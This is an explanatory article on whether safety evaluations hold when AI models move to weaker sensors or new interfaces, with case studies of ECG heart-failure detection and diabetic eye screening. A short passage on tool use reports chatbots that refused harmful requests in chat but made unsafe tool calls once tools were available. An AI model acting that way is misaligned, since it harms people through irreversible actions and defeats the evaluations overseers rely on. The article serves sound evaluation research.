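# Do safety evaluations survive when a model is moved to weaker inputs or new interfaces?

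## What a test result covers when the inputs change

A safety evaluation measures how often a system makes errors or takes actions that could cause harm. Hospitals, regulators and AI developers use the results to decide whether to put a system to work. Each evaluation uses particular inputs, such as eye photographs from one make of camera or typed questions in a chat window. People then often use the model on other inputs because the original equipment is expensive or the original channel is inconvenient. For example, a clinic may connect a hospital-trained program to a handheld camera, or a company may add voice input and, later, web browsing to its chatbot.

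A model's input regime is the device, setting, operator and processing through which data reach it. Its interface is the channel through which it receives input and acts, such as chat, speech, a browser or a set of tools. Porting a model means using it in an input regime or interface other than the one in which it was evaluated.

In *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. On clean hospital recordings, the model scored 0.895 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added noise from a portable device to the same recordings, with twice as much noise as signal, the same model scored 0.723. How useful the 0.895 is to someone using the portable device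 depends on what the score measures and why it fell.

### What the common scores measure

Most medical models of this type give each patient a score, often between 0 and 1, and the people who deploy them choose a threshold above which the system gives a positive answer. In an invented screening program, 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, the model can return only four scores, and the threshold is 0.5. The last column is used later, when the program buys a new sensor.

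| Score, old sensor | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Score, new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 70 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 270 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 540 | 0.4 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags. On the old sensor, the top two rows are above the threshold and contain 90 of the 100 sick patients, so sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people the test clears. The program clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so specificity is also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick. The program flags 180 people, 90 of whom are sick, so the value is 50%.

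Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the population that has the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 10 people in 1,000 were sick, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. Moving a test from the hospital to the general population can cause this drop even when the sensor is just as good.

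AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random sick person scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The 0.895 above is an AUROC, and the invented program's is 0.94. AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, not on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models whose scores run on different scales. For the same reason, it cannot detect one of the most common problems after a port.

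Suppose the new sensor takes slightly brighter images and every patient's score rises by 0.2. The ranking is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.94. But the program's threshold is still 0.5, and everyone in the third row now scores above it. The system flags 98 of the sick patients, up from 90, and 360 of the healthy ones, also up from 90. Specificity falls from 90% to 60% and positive predictive value from 50% to 21%. AUROC alone would show no change and sensitivity alone would show an improvement, even though four times as many healthy people go for unnecessary follow-up tests. If every score had fallen by 0.2 instead, the program would have missed 40 of the 100 sick patients rather than 10, and AUROC would still have been 0.94.

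When a model is moved to new inputs in practice, both its scores and their ranking usually change. In the ECG experiment, specificity at the original threshold fell from 0.688 to 0.132 while sensitivity rose. For similar reasons, *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a primer on wearable ECGs, recommends that researchers publish positive predictive values and false-alarm rates alongside AUROC.

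All of these figures assume that the system gave an answer. The non-answer rate is the share of cases in which it rejects the input or returns no result, and how those cases are counted can greatly change the results. The systematic review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a trial of the Apple Watch as a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 100% when patients could repeat a recording after an inconclusive result. But the watch could not classify 27.9% of first recordings, and counting unclassifiable or poor tracings as wrong answers lowered sensitivity to 66.2% and specificity to 73.4%. Both pairs of figures are valid, and which one is relevant depends on whether somebody will be there to repeat the recording.

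The refusal rate, the usual safety score for chatbots, is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A tool call is a structured command by which a language model makes other software act, for example by sending a message or transferring money. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model declining because the request is harmful and declining because it has no means of carrying it out. The distinction matters when a model tested as a chatbot is given tools. For example, a chatbot with no e-mail access that is asked to send a threatening message may reply only that it cannot send e-mail. A careless scorer would count that as a safe refusal, though the obstacle disappears once the chatbot gets an e-mail account. The paper also cautions that the absence of an explicit refusal does not show that the model was willing to comply.

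### Two reasons why error rises

A model can do worse on a new input because the input contains less useful information, or because nobody has fitted the model to it. To separate these causes, we need a single measure of error. If a missed patient in the invented program counts as much as ten false alarms, the weighted error on the old sensor is 10 misses × 10, plus 90 false alarms, or 190. On the new sensor it is 2 misses × 10, plus 360 false alarms, or 380. The error per patient has doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

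Write X for the richer input, Z for the weaker one, and R(X) and R(Z) for the model's error on each. Write R\* for the best achievable error, meaning the lowest that any model whatever could reach with that input. A model's excess is the distance between the two, R − R\*. It follows by simple subtraction that

R(Z) − R(X) = [R\*(Z) − R\*(X)] + [(R(Z) − R\*(Z)) − (R(X) − R\*(X))]

The first bracket is the information loss, the part of the drop that no model could avoid because the weaker input carries less information about the answer. The second is the mismatch loss, which arises because the model does not fit its new input. Retraining and recalibration can reduce only the mismatch loss, because they change the model and R\* already accounts for every possible model. Reducing the information loss requires more information, for example from a better sensor or a repeat measurement.

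In the invented program, the whole increase of 0.19 is mismatch loss. Brightening an image by a fixed amount is reversible as long as no detail washes out, so an ideal model could undo it and R\* is the same for both sensors. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 restores the original 90% and 90%. This is recalibration, which means resetting a model's threshold or scores using data from the new input regime. It takes little effort, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking. If blur causes the model to give a sick patient a lower score than a healthy one, no threshold will flag the first and clear the second. Retraining on blurred images might teach the model to use another sign of the disease, but only if one survives the blur.

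Nobody can observe R\* directly, which limits how precisely we can make the split on real data, but a second model gives a bound. Khunte and colleagues trained a second version of their network on artificially noisy recordings. On the portable-device noise, it reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.723 for the standard version. We can measure error as 1 − AUROC, the chance of ranking a sick and a healthy person the wrong way round. Moving to the portable-device noise raised the standard model's error by 0.172, and noise training recovered 0.148 of that. The remaining 0.024 could be lost information, or a better model might recover some of it.

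A second model that does better on the same weak input proves that the first model's error was avoidable, but failing to find such a model proves very little, because the right one may not have been tried yet. A small drop in performance after a port also doesn't show that the new input is nearly as informative as the old one. Mismatch loss can be negative, because a model that relied on a misleading detail in sharp images may do better once blur hides it, and that gain can mask a real loss of information.

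### Why a degraded copy cannot allow a lower error

The claim that information loss is never negative for a degraded input comes from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). The paper treats any observation as an "experiment", meaning a set of probability distributions over possible results, one for each possible state of the world. For a screening test, the states are "sick" and "healthy". One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever set of actions is available to the decision-maker, any pattern of average losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever a random procedure that does not use the true state can turn the results of the first experiment into results with the same probability distribution, in each state, as those of the second.

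Let X be a sharp photograph and Z the same photograph with blur added. A clinic that has X can blur it and then apply the best possible model for blurred photographs, which gives an error of R\*(Z). R\*(X) therefore cannot exceed R\*(Z), and it may be lower. A clinic that has only the blurred photograph cannot recover the sharp one from it.

Blackwell's 1951 paper also proved the converse when there are just two states. The modern theorem is general. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) states it, one experiment is worth at least as much as another in all decision problems if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves the inequality for R\* for any loss function, so it holds whether a missed patient counts as much as ten false alarms or a thousand. For questions with two possible answers, Blackwell's *Equivalent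 Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that experiments can be compared by their rates of false alarms and missed cases. At any given rate of false alarms, the best model for the sharp photograph misses no more patients than the best model for the blurred one.

This result concerns only the best achievable error, so a well-trained model on a cheap sensor can still beat a poor model on an expensive one. It also assumes degradation in Blackwell's sense, which, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) points out, adds the same noise in every state. If people with the disease have shakier hands and so make noisier recordings at home, the noise is itself a clue to the diagnosis. A recording made by a nurse would not contain that clue, so the home recording is no longer a degraded copy of the nurse's, and the best achievable error from the home recording could even be lower.

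### When the patients change along with the sensor

The split compares two inputs for the same patients and the same question. Actual ports seldom keep both the same. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguished five ways in which the data a model is used on can differ from the data used to develop it.

| Type of shift | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
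| Population | The people examined | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
| Annotation | How experts label the same image | Labelling policy, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Baseline rates, selection of cases |
| Manifestation | How the condition shows in the body | Anatomical signs of the same disease |
| Acquisition | How a device records the same anatomy | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |

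Acquisition shift is a change in how data are captured while the patients and the task stay the same. Adding device noise to existing ECGs is a nearly pure case. Castro and colleagues describe a more typical case, a hypothetical prostate cancer model. Its developers use images of mostly younger men from a 3-tesla research scanner, but the clinics that adopt it have 1.5-tesla scanners and older patients. The drop in image quality is acquisition shift, and the difference in the size and appearance of the prostates is population shift. If both differences occur in the training data, so that image quality varies with cancer risk, a model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer.

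*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* applies the same scheme to models that lost accuracy between institutions, and finds all five shifts relevant. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, where the original data came from. Cancers made up 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. With differences that large, the difference in error between two sites combines the effect of the equipment with everything else that changed, so it can't be used to measure information loss. A fair estimate requires testing the old and new devices on the same patients, or on comparable groups.

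### Weaker input, different input, new means of action

So far, the new input has been a worse version of the old one, such as a noisier ECG or a lower-resolution scan. The possible answers are the same, but the input carries less information about which is right. The formula works as intended for this kind of weaker input, because the information loss is never negative and the remainder can be repaired.

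Changing the input from text to speech changes the kind of information it carries. A spoken question lacks spelling and punctuation but has a tone of voice and background noise. Speech may make a drug's name harder to identify and the caller's distress easier to notice. The subtraction is still valid if the error measure is the same before and after, but the first bracket can now be positive for one question and negative for another, so it no longer represents an unavoidable increase in error. This is a general feature of Blackwell's ordering, which, as *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes, is demanding and leaves many experiments not comparable. An average can also hide the trade-off. Error may fall slightly overall but rise badly on drug names, and the original test set contained no voices, so it cannot show which cases to check.

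A model that gains new ways to act can cause harms that the old test never scored. Blackwell's definition covers every possible set of actions, but each comparison uses the same set for both experiments. Giving a chatbot access to a bank account changes the set, even if its input stays identical and no information is lost. The model can now transfer money, but the earlier error measure counted harmful sentences, not transfers. Subtracting the old error from the new one would therefore mean subtracting two different quantities.

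The new harms can be more serious as well as more numerous. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observe that people can filter or ignore harmful text, whereas the effects of a forbidden tool call may be irreversible as soon as it executes. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that their five models had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. A refusal rate from chat is therefore a poor substitute for listing the forbidden actions and counting how often the model attempts them.

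## Diabetic eye screening on new cameras and in new clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. It is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, but doctors can prevent most of that blindness if they find the disease early. Screening programs therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, usually every year or two. A trained grader looks for signs such as leaking or blocked vessels and places each eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe, or proliferative, the stage in which abnormal new vessels grow. Graders also look for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Programs commonly refer patients with macular edema or at least moderate retinopathy to an eye specialist.

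Software could take over much of this grading, and specialists are scarce. Thailand, for example, has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. But the clinics that most need the software often have cheaper cameras, worse lighting and less experienced operators than the places where developers collected their photographs.

### Google's system in Thailand and India

Google's system grades retinopathy and macular edema and judges whether a photograph is good enough to grade. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) tested it on archived photographs from Thailand's national screening program, which used cameras from at least six manufacturers. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 95.7%. The program's graders, one from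 each of 13 health regions, had a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 98.2%.

These figures come from 25,326 of the archive's 29,943 photographs. The researchers left out the rest, about 15%, because the human grader, the system or both had called them ungradable. The reference standard was also somewhat lenient. Specialists reviewed the photographs on which the grader and the system disagreed about referable disease, but where the two agreed, their answer usually counted as correct. A case that both had missed would therefore normally be counted as healthy. Specialists also checked a sample of the agreed answers and confirmed 96.3% of them overall for moderate or worse disease.

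Google then installed the system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses there had been sending photographs to a specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for a result, which the system could in principle give in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the results, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

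Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected photographs in which they saw no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Slow internet connections added delays because the system graded the photographs on a remote server. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

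In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, lead researcher Beede (2020) explains that blurs or dark areas in a photograph can hide the anatomy the system needs for a definite result. The system may therefore be right to reject the photograph, but someone has to decide what happens to the patient. During the study, the team stopped automatically referring every patient whose photograph was rejected, and instead had eye specialists review the photograph alongside the patient's medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the model.

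In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy in live use on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular edema, it was correct for 94.7% of patients, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who checked the same images as a safety measure had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%. The system was therefore comparable to specialists in live use as well as on archived images. Its sensitivity was lower than the 97.0% in the earlier test, but that test defined disease differently, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of moving to live use.

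Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that the program rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study. The program referred 2,412 of the patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A clinic that saw only the sensitivity and specificity would not know to arrange follow-up for almost a third of its patients. Yuan and Lee (2022), in their commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that specialist care may not be available for everyone a program refers. They also note that the trial did not establish some expected benefits, such as more patients following up on a referral because they hear the result on the spot.

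The largest deployment was in southern India, where the system screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of 4,537 of them from 45 sites and had US ophthalmologists regrade the photographs. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, but moderate cases are also referred, so the program referred every patient in the sample whom the ophthalmologists graded as severe or proliferative.

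These figures again cover only gradable photographs. Operators in India could take up to three photographs per eye and then widen the pupil with drops if all of them failed, yet the system still classified 20.9% of the sample as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. In the 11 Thai clinics, it also returned no grade for about one photograph in five. The Indian sample, which dates from January 2019 to July 2023, included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, and this may have removed some of the hardest cases.

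### How to count a photograph that gets no answer

In a hypothetical screening program, 100 of 1,000 people have diabetic eye disease, and the system rejects a fifth of the photographs from those with the disease and a fifth from those without it.

| System's response | Sick people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the photograph | 76 | 36 |
| Clears the photograph | 4 | 684 |
| Rejects the photograph | 20 | 180 |
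| Total | 100 | 900 |

The same results give three different pairs of figures, depending on how the evaluators count the 200 rejected photographs.

| Treatment of rejected photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 76 of 80, or 95% | 684 of 720, or 95% |
| Count them as wrong answers | 76 of 100, or 76% | 684 of 900, or 76% |
| Count them as positive results | 96 of 100, or 96% | 684 of 900, or 76% |

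Excluding the rejected photographs measures how well the system reads the images it accepts. Counting them as wrong answers measures how often a person who comes for screening gets a correct answer from the system. Counting them as positive fits a program that sends every patient with a rejected photograph to a specialist. That program refers 312 people, of whom 96 are sick, so its positive predictive value is 31%. Excluding the rejected photographs would raise it to 68%.

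Leaving them out also rewards a developer for making the system reject more photographs. If a stricter quality filter in the example also rejected the photographs of the four sick people whom the system had wrongly cleared, sensitivity would rise from 95% to 100% without the system finding any more cases. In practice, a filter tends to remove the photographs hardest to read, so some of the accuracy on the rest comes from the filter. Brant and colleagues say that the developers of the Indian system set its filter to favour accurate grading of the photographs that pass, and that an institution could choose a different setting.

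We can roughly repeat this calculation for real patients using the Indian results. The ophthalmologists found 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. The system missed four, and its sensitivity of 97.0% implies that only about 133 patients were counted, so it probably returned no grade for the other 13 or so. If we count those as misses, sensitivity falls to about 88%. The filter did not harm these ungraded patients as long as they kept their appointments, because the program referred everyone with an ungradable photograph. But older patients were more likely to need an extra appointment. The system rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common in old age.

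In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight commercial systems in north-east London, counting unreadable images and technical failures as positive results. This suited the intended use, in which a human grader would look at everything the software did not clear. The same rule would be misleading where patients seldom act on a referral. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) followed up 64 people referred by a rural clinic in Punjab. Only nine were known to have acted on the advice, and five of those went to facilities with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

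A low non-answer rate can also mean that a system is grading unreadable photographs. The system in the Punjab clinic rejected only 4 of 686 eyes, but human graders found 50 of the 686 ungradable, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. For most of these 50 eyes, the system reported a result from a photograph that the graders considered unreadable. Nobody can say whether those results were right, because there were no human grades to compare them with.

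### Two results on one handheld camera

The Optomed Aurora is a handheld retinal camera, which a clinic can carry to patients more easily than a tabletop model. Two groups of researchers tested software on it and got very different results.

Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, photographed 156 patients in Finland with the Aurora and gave the unprocessed images to 21 algorithms from different providers. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy ranged from 13.3% to 96.7% (mean 77.5%), and specificity from 20% to 100% (mean 80.6%). Most algorithms returned an answer for every patient, but one returned none for 28.2% of patients. All 21 providers had trained and validated their products for this task, and eight products carried the European CE mark.

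AEYE Health first tested its commercial system, AEYE-DS, on a tabletop camera, the Topcon NW400. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and two further ones on a handheld camera, the Aurora. Several of the researchers work for the company. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system for the Aurora on this evidence, and its summary (FDA, 2024) describes the software algorithm as identical on both cameras. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, which show how far chance alone might have moved each result.

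| Study | Camera | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Topcon NW400, tabletop | 517 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 317 of those in AEYE-1 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 362 new patients | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

AEYE-2 is the closest of these to a pure acquisition shift, because its patients had already taken part in the tabletop study. Specificity was slightly higher on the handheld camera, and the intervals overlap. Specificity differed by five percentage points between the two handheld studies, which is more than either differed from the tabletop study. The intervals for sensitivity are wide because only about 12% of the patients had the disease, or about 40 people in each handheld study. The data are therefore compatible with both no loss of sensitivity on the new camera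 and a loss of about ten points.

The two teams recruited different kinds of patients. Kubin and colleagues took 106 consecutive patients from a mobile screening unit and added 50 from a hospital eye clinic to include more severe retinopathy and other retinal diseases. Those other diseases were the most common cause of false alarms. The AEYE-DS studies excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, blurred vision, blocked retinal veins or past retinal surgery, which left fewer misleading cases. This difference may explain part of the gap in specificity, but it is a poor explanation for the low sensitivities in Finland, since advanced disease is usually easier to detect.

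The AEYE-DS test was harder because its reference standard did not depend on the handheld photographs. In the Finnish study, two retina specialists graded the same handheld photographs that the software read. If the Aurora had failed to capture a small bleed, neither the specialists nor the software would have seen it, and the software's negative result would have been counted as correct. The study therefore measured how well each algorithm read the images, but could not detect what the camera missed. For AEYE-DS, a professional photographer took separate wide-field photographs through dilated pupils, along with a cross-sectional scan of the retina, and three readers at an independent centre graded them. Any disease that the handheld camera failed to capture counted as a miss. In AEYE-3, sensitivity was 93% when the readers used only the wide-field photographs and 90% when they also used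 the scans.

AEYE-DS had an advantage in image quality because its operators could retake poor photographs. They had never photographed a retina before, but the software immediately flagged images that were too poor. They could try three times, then widen the pupil with drops and try three more times. In AEYE-3, only 75% of patients had a result after the first submission, but 99% had one by the end. The Finnish algorithms received a fixed set of photographs, with no retakes. The 99% therefore reflects the combination of software, camera and retakes. A clinic that allows one attempt per patient should expect something closer to 75%.

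Thresholds may also explain some of the spread in Finland. Each provider chose its own threshold, and Kubin and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about those choices. An algorithm whose scores run low on Aurora images would miss many sick patients even if it ranked everyone perfectly, like the invented program whose scores all fell by 0.2. Recalibration could fix that, but sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold do not show whether an algorithm has this problem or one that recalibration could not fix. AEYE Health took part, but the study does not identify the algorithms, so AEYE's result cannot be compared with those from the company's own trials.

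Kubin and colleagues did not photograph their patients with a tabletop camera, so their study cannot show how much of the spread came from the Aurora. Other comparisons suggest much of it would have appeared anyway. Rudnicka and colleagues tested eight systems in London on routine screening photographs from approved cameras, with dilated pupils and two images per eye. Sensitivity for referable disease still ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the systems wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of visits where graders had found no retinopathy. Retinal Physician's review cites a similar test of seven algorithms on 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

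Duggal and colleagues tested three algorithms with a low-cost benchtop camera in northern India. Sensitivity ranged from about 60% to 98%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. The least specific algorithm reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the reference grader found it in 27%. A fourth algorithm, which had FDA approval, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

### The same patients on several cameras

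*Handheld Fundus Camera for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* compares the handheld Aurora with a tabletop camera on the same 213 patients, using human graders. The graders found retinopathy in 26.0% of eyes on the Aurora and 22.7% on the tabletop camera, and called fewer than 1% of eyes ungradable on either. The higher figure for the Aurora could include false alarms, so it does not prove that the Aurora is better. But the results make it unlikely that Aurora photographs generally lack the information graders need.

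In *Two Handheld Retinograph Devices Evaluated by Ophthalmologists and an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (2024), Romero-Aroca, Fontoba-Poveda and colleagues compared three cameras on 2,130 patients in Spain and ran their own algorithm on all the images.

| Camera | Images that ophthalmologists could not grade, after pupil dilation | Algorithm's sensitivity for any retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hospital device | 0.93% | 99% |
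| Optomed Aurora, handheld | 7.98% | 99% |
| Smartphone-based camera | 27.98% | 89% |

On the Aurora, the algorithm was as sensitive as on the standard device, and almost the only drawback was more unusable photographs. On the smartphone-based camera, the algorithm also missed more disease, mainly mild cases, which show only tiny bulges in the vessels. It found all the severe cases on all three cameras. The smartphone-based camera gave the worst results of the three despite having the highest resolution, at 28.4 megapixels against 5 for the others. Operators struggled to focus it on the retina.

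An algorithm can perform poorly even on good photographs. *Artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that the Aurora's built-in software had a sensitivity and a specificity of 96.8% each, while another research group's algorithm had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 40.7% on Aurora images. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different patients and definitions of disease, but the camera probably doesn't explain the low specificity, since human graders and other software can read its images.

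### Why models with equal test scores diverge on a new camera

Algorithms from different companies have different designs, training photographs and thresholds, which could explain why they respond differently to a new camera. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can respond differently to a new camera even when they share all three and have nearly the same test scores.

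Training a neural network usually starts with some of its internal settings at random values and adjusts the settings until the network does well on the training data. Many different combinations of settings can do equally well. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return any of a large number of models that do equally well on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to solving for more unknowns than there are equations. For example, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10, but the choice between them matters if someone needs to know x − y, which is 0 for the first and 8 for the second.

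One network might detect small bleeds mostly by their colour and another mostly by their shape. Both would pass a test on photographs from familiar cameras. If a new camera reproduces reds differently, the first network may fail while the second works as before, and the earlier test would not have revealed this difference between them.

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a retinal model similar to Google's. The versions differed only in the random values at the start of the final stage of training. The researchers then measured how much the ten AUROCs varied on a standard test set of 3,712 photographs from the types of camera used in training, and on 287 photographs from a type not used in training. The scores varied more on the new type of camera, even after the researchers allowed for the extra noise that comes from a smaller test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p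 = 0.007). If the true variation had been equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred attempts.

They also looked at calibration, which is how well a model's scores match the frequency of disease. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 have the disease. Two of the ten versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. With the same threshold, a clinic would therefore get different rates of missed cases and false alarms depending on which version it received.

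The variation among the ten models grew on a new camera, but this experiment doesn't show that any of them became unsafe. In the same paper, the researchers found a larger effect in ordinary image recognition, where they trained 50 copies of a standard network. On normal photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

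The fall in average accuracy affects all the copies and comes from both information loss and mismatch loss. The variation between copies is a separate problem that cannot come from information loss, because every copy received the same pixelated images.

Underspecification also differs from the better-known problem of a misleading clue in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. Any model that performed as well as possible on those training images would have learned to use the ink, so a developer who found the fault in one version could expect it in the next. With underspecification, one version may have a fault that another lacks, for no reason the developer can see. Success on a new camera is therefore evidence about the specific trained model tested, and much weaker evidence about a retrained version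 with the same name.

Developers can reduce the role of chance by combining several networks. The system that Raumviboonsuk and colleagues tested on the Thai archive combined the outputs of ten. This should even out differences caused by random starting values, but it cannot correct an error that all ten share. AEYE Health avoided the issue by using the same algorithm for both cameras. Retraining it on Aurora photographs might have improved the handheld results, but the earlier tabletop figures would then have applied to a different model.

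In India, Duggal and colleagues chose the best of their three algorithms and asked its developer to improve how it graded disease stages and macular edema. After four months of changes, they tested the new version on 343 patients at the Punjab clinic. Their paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6% for detecting retinopathy, but this conflicts with their own counts. The system reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders in 189, so the system can have found at most about two-thirds of the graders' cases. Sensitivity for macular edema was 26.5%, even after the developer's changes.

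## Heart-failure detection moved from hospital electrocardiograms to watches and stethoscopes

Heart failure is a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. In about half of patients, the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies most of the body, contracts too weakly. Doctors measure the strength of this chamber by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that leaves with each beat. A healthy heart ejects at least 50%, and researchers usually count 40% or less as weak.

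Measuring the ejection fraction normally takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is expensive and needs a trained operator. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022) cites a UK National Health Service (NHS) estimate that 80% of heart-failure diagnoses happen in hospital, although 40% of patients had earlier symptoms that should have led to an assessment. An ECG is much cheaper than an echocardiogram, but doctors cannot reliably recognise a low ejection fraction from one. Developers have trained neural networks to detect it from hospital ECGs and have since adapted the networks to watches and stethoscopes, which record less of the heart's signal, usually with more noise.

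### What twelve leads record and what one keeps

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. A lead is a measurement of the resulting voltage along one direction through the body. The standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes on the arms, legs and chest to produce twelve leads, each from a different angle. A smartwatch can record lead I, the voltage between the two arms, when the wearer touches the watch with a finger of the opposite hand.

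A normal heartbeat appears on an ECG as a small bump called the P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a broader bump called the T wave. None of these measures pumping, but disease that weakens the heart muscle often changes how the electrical signal travels through it, which alters the shape and timing of the waves. Developers use many ECGs from patients who also had an echocardiogram to adjust a network until its scores separate weak hearts from normal ones. The network can use any pattern that helps, including ones doctors do not look for.

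Mayourian, Asztalos and colleagues (2026), in *Single lead electrocardiographic detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, trained a network to detect weak pumping of the left ventricle in children and in people born with heart defects. They then mapped which parts of the single-lead recording most influenced its scores. The main signs of weak pumping were a long delay between the P wave and the QRS complex, a wide QRS complex and a low T wave.

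One lead usually shows all three waves, but only from one angle. It can therefore miss a shortage of blood, which may affect only one region of the heart and be visible only from certain directions. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites a study of patients with unstable coronary disease in which a single lead missed 42% of events. The primer also describes an attempt to reconstruct all twelve leads from one or two. The models tended to produce an average patient's recording instead of the individual's, as we would expect if one or two leads don't contain the information needed to reconstruct the rest.

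The loss appears to be much smaller for detecting a weakly pumping heart. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) compares two networks with the same design and training patients, one using all twelve leads and the other only lead I. On other patients from the same health system, the AUROCs for an ejection fraction below 40% were 0.90 with twelve leads and 0.89 with lead I. The other eleven leads helped more with detecting a mildly reduced ejection fraction (0.81 and 0.78) and heart failure with a normal ejection fraction (0.80 and 0.75).

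### From the Mayo Clinic's hospital model to portable devices

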